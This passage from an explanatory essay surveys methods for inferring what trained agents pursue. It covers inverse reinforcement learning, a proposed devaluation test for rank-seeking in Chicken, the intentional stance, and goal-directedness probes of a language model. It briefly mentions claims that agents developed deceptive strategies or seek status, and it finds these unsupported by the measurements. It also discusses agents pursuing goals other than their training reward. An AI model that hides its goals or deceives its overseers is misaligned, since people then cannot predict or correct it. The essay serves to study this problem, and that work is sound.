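R lists the reward for each state. P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action 1 and under any other action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ discounts later rewards. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the total reward the agent can expect starting from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires action 1 to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to.

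A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because every state is then worth the same. If a set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal, doubling them all does too. In Chicken, suppose A always escalates against B, which always yields. If two doves get 0 each, A's behaviour is optimal for any positive reward for a hawk that meets a dove, so an onlooker can't tell whether that reward is 5 or 500. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform its alternatives by the widest margin. This is a useful convention, but it can't show that the agent has that reward.

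Watching the same agent in more than one environment helps to identify its objective. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) resolve the ambiguity for a class of agents that act with some randomness, provided that the observer sees them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly allowed the agent's behaviour to be compared across environments.

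That approach assumes that the observer knows how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. An agent that always yields to B could therefore be any of the following:

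- It cares about nothing, and its planner yields to B whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward for each action it takes, and chooses the action with the highest reward.
- It gets a penalty for each action it takes, and its planner always chooses the worst action available.

An observer cannot identify an agent's objective just by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and by this measure the three odd explanations are among the simplest. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little length. By simplicity alone, an observer can barely distinguish an agent that seeks rank and is good at getting it from one that hates rank and is very bad at avoiding it.

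They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a sensible plan, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. They are concerned with inferring what people want. Someone who builds a simulation is better placed, because they can inspect the learning algorithm and the reward. This makes the strangest explanations implausible, since a standard algorithm is unlikely to produce a planner that systematically chooses the worst action. But CoinRun shows that knowing the reward isn't enough to determine what the agent learned to pursue.

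### Making dominance unprofitable

Suppose a dominant agent in Chicken places an extra value of r points on each meeting in which it escalates and its partner yields. If r is 0, the agent wants only points. Against a partner that yields, escalating is worth 5 + r and yielding is worth 0, so the agent escalates whether it wants points, rank or both.

If the reward for a hawk that meets a dove is cut from 5 to −3, an agent that wants only points should always yield, because yielding is now better against a dove (0 rather than −3) as well as against a hawk (−2 rather than −10). For an agent that values rank at r points per meeting, escalating against a dove is worth −3 + r, so it should keep escalating if r is more than 3.

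Rachum and colleagues did not run this test, and it wouldn't work on their agents as they are. Each agent sees only its opponent's number. Without further training, its network will respond to that number as it did before, even if the payoffs have changed. Continued escalation would therefore show only habit, with each pair losing a combined 5 points per meeting when both agents could get 0 by yielding.

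Resuming the training would make escalation rarer because escalating now loses points, but it would also change the agent. The experimenter would confirm that the algorithm responds to the reward, which was already known, and would learn very little about what the agent had been pursuing.

### A test from animal psychology

Animal psychologists get around this problem by making a reward less desirable and testing whether the animal still works for it. In experiments published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the food away from the lever, so that those rats came to dislike it. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced food, so they couldn't learn there that the food had become unpleasant. The rats that disliked the food pressed less than the others. This suggests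 that they had been pressing to get the food, because the dislike wouldn't have affected a purely habitual response. Later experiments found that rats could become less sensitive to such a change after much longer training.

The key feature of this *devaluation test* is that the animal can learn about the new value without further training on the action itself. A version for rank could use a longer game of Chicken:

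- *Information.* Each agent sees its opponent's number, the current reward for a win (escalating against an agent that yields), everyone's total wins and the number of rounds left. Total wins determine rank.
- *Early rounds of training.* A win that would raise an agent's rank loses it 3 points, but the higher place brings 1 extra point in every later round. The agent can also buy a token for 3 points, which pays back at the same rate. Both offers come early enough to make a profit. Every other win brings 5 points.
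- *Last rounds of training.* Every win brings 5 points, and there are no tokens. Training therefore never penalises an agent for seeking rank when it is too late to profit.
- *Test.* The experimenter stops the training and shows the agent a reward of −3 in the last round, against an opponent that has always yielded to it. In half the tests, one more win would raise the agent's rank. In separate tests, the agent can buy a token.

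Different objectives then predict different choices:

| What the agent pursues | Loses 3 points to rise in rank | Loses 3 points for a win that leaves its rank the same | Buys a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | No | No | No |
| Points, without grasping that the game is ending | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank for its own sake | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing, but it has a habit of escalating against this opponent | Yes | Yes | No |

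The comparison with the token matters most. A token and a higher rank took the same number of points to buy and brought the same return in training, so an agent that wants only points has no reason to buy one but not the other in the last round. If most agents buy both, the experimenter will have to use some other purchase to teach them about the end of the game, then repeat the test. If an agent buys only rank, the experimenter can increase the points required until it stops, which would show roughly how many points a higher rank is worth to it.

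Even a clear result would need to be repeated across many separately trained agents, because one network might treat tokens and ranks differently by chance, just as chance determines which agent becomes dominant in Chicken Coop.

### Describing a system as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to ascribe goals to a system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) summarises two of his ways of predicting what a system will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws that govern the system's parts. The *intentional stance* ignores the parts and treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which is justified if it improves the predictions.

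By this standard, we have little reason to attribute a goal to Ray's hyper-parasite, because anyone can trace its code and predict exactly what it will do. But PHASEONE[big] uses a large language model, and nobody can work through the model's calculations by hand, so asking what the agent was trying to achieve may be the only practical way to predict its next assignment.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into a calculation. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" acts to optimise some function. With equal prior odds, the probability that a path τ came from an agent is:

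P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and p_device(τ) is its probability averaged over many possible input-output rules. Langosco and colleagues applied this test to paths through a small maze. A policy that always found the goal scored 0.9999, as did one that reliably went to where the goal used to be. A policy that got lost when its starting point changed scored 0.07. The test distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the researchers note that it becomes impractical in large environments and doesn't naturally fit systems with several agents.

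*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A trained Chicken Coop network fails this test by itself, because it would keep escalating after the payoffs changed. The network and its training algorithm together would pass. A DomWorld agent would also fail, because its rule for attacking stays the same whatever fighting achieves.

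*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that Kenton's method can give different answers for two models of essentially the same system, depending on which variables the modeller includes. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of how well assuming that a system optimises a given goal predicts its behaviour. But this measure alone can't show whether an agent seeks points or rank. In the original game of Chicken, a dominant agent always escalates against a partner that yields, and assuming either goal predicts this perfectly.

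### Warnings against reading goals in

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well an observer's formal model fits the system. In their example, a mouse in a maze runs straight to a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and each goal predicts different behaviour in another maze.

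Another version of the maze example has two mice. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This matters for social simulations because they always involve other agents. In Chicken Coop, however, the calculations are easy because there are only two actions and one opponent at a time.

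The question of how finely to describe a goal is harder to avoid. An agent that passed the proposed test might be pursuing rank in general, a higher position in this particular table, or victory over whoever is just above it. Further tests can rule out some of these descriptions, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. For most purposes, an experimenter needs only enough detail to predict how the agent will behave in the situations that matter.

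Others treat goals as a useful way of speaking. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends describing even a thermostat "as if" it were an agent, whether or not it lacks something that true agents have. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and doubts that we can separate agents from non-agents in principle. It is therefore harmless to say that a hyper-parasite seeks hosts, but saying so tells us little about how the hyper-parasite works.

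Rajcic and Søgaard warn against relying solely on anthropomorphic explanations, and the literature on rank shows why. Barkett measured only deference, but he discusses the risks of models "seeking status". He also cites Leibo's work as an example of agents that developed deceptive strategies, although in Gathering, Leibo's team measured how often agents fired a beam. The measurements support neither the status-seeking motive nor the deception.

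### Measuring goals in language-model agents

An agent that fails to reach a goal may still have been pursuing it. A low-ranking agent, for example, may be trying hard to rise but doing it badly. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that allows for this. Everitt's team first measures what a model can do in controlled tasks, then calculates how well it could perform with those abilities, and compares this with how well it actually performs.

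In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a fully visible grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that had learned only to move right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed some of these tests.

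The researchers then tested the model with keys it didn't need. In 100 runs on a grid with a key but no door, it picked up the key 17 per cent of the time. Of its moves that didn't follow a shortest path to the goal, 75 per cent went towards the key. In another grid, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The key-collecting agent in Langosco's maze behaved similarly, but it had learned the value of keys from its own rewards.

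To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the same calculation for random errors.

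Altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when all the network's layers were altered at once, and only at certain points in the text. The paper therefore acknowledges that it hasn't established that the reconstructed map causes the model's moves.

Better access to a model's internal activity may matter because behaviour is limited evidence, even for capable agents. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and calculate bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on what an observer can learn from behavioural data alone.

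Researchers could adapt the useless key to study status. Suppose a model has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and a badge lies two steps off the shortest path. The researchers tell the model that the badge has no effect, and call it "Chief" in half the runs and "Item 7" in the other half. If the model takes the detour only for "Chief", the word must be attracting it, probably through associations from its training text. If the model takes the detour only when other agents are watching and can see the badge, that would be better evidence that it is acting to raise its standing with them.
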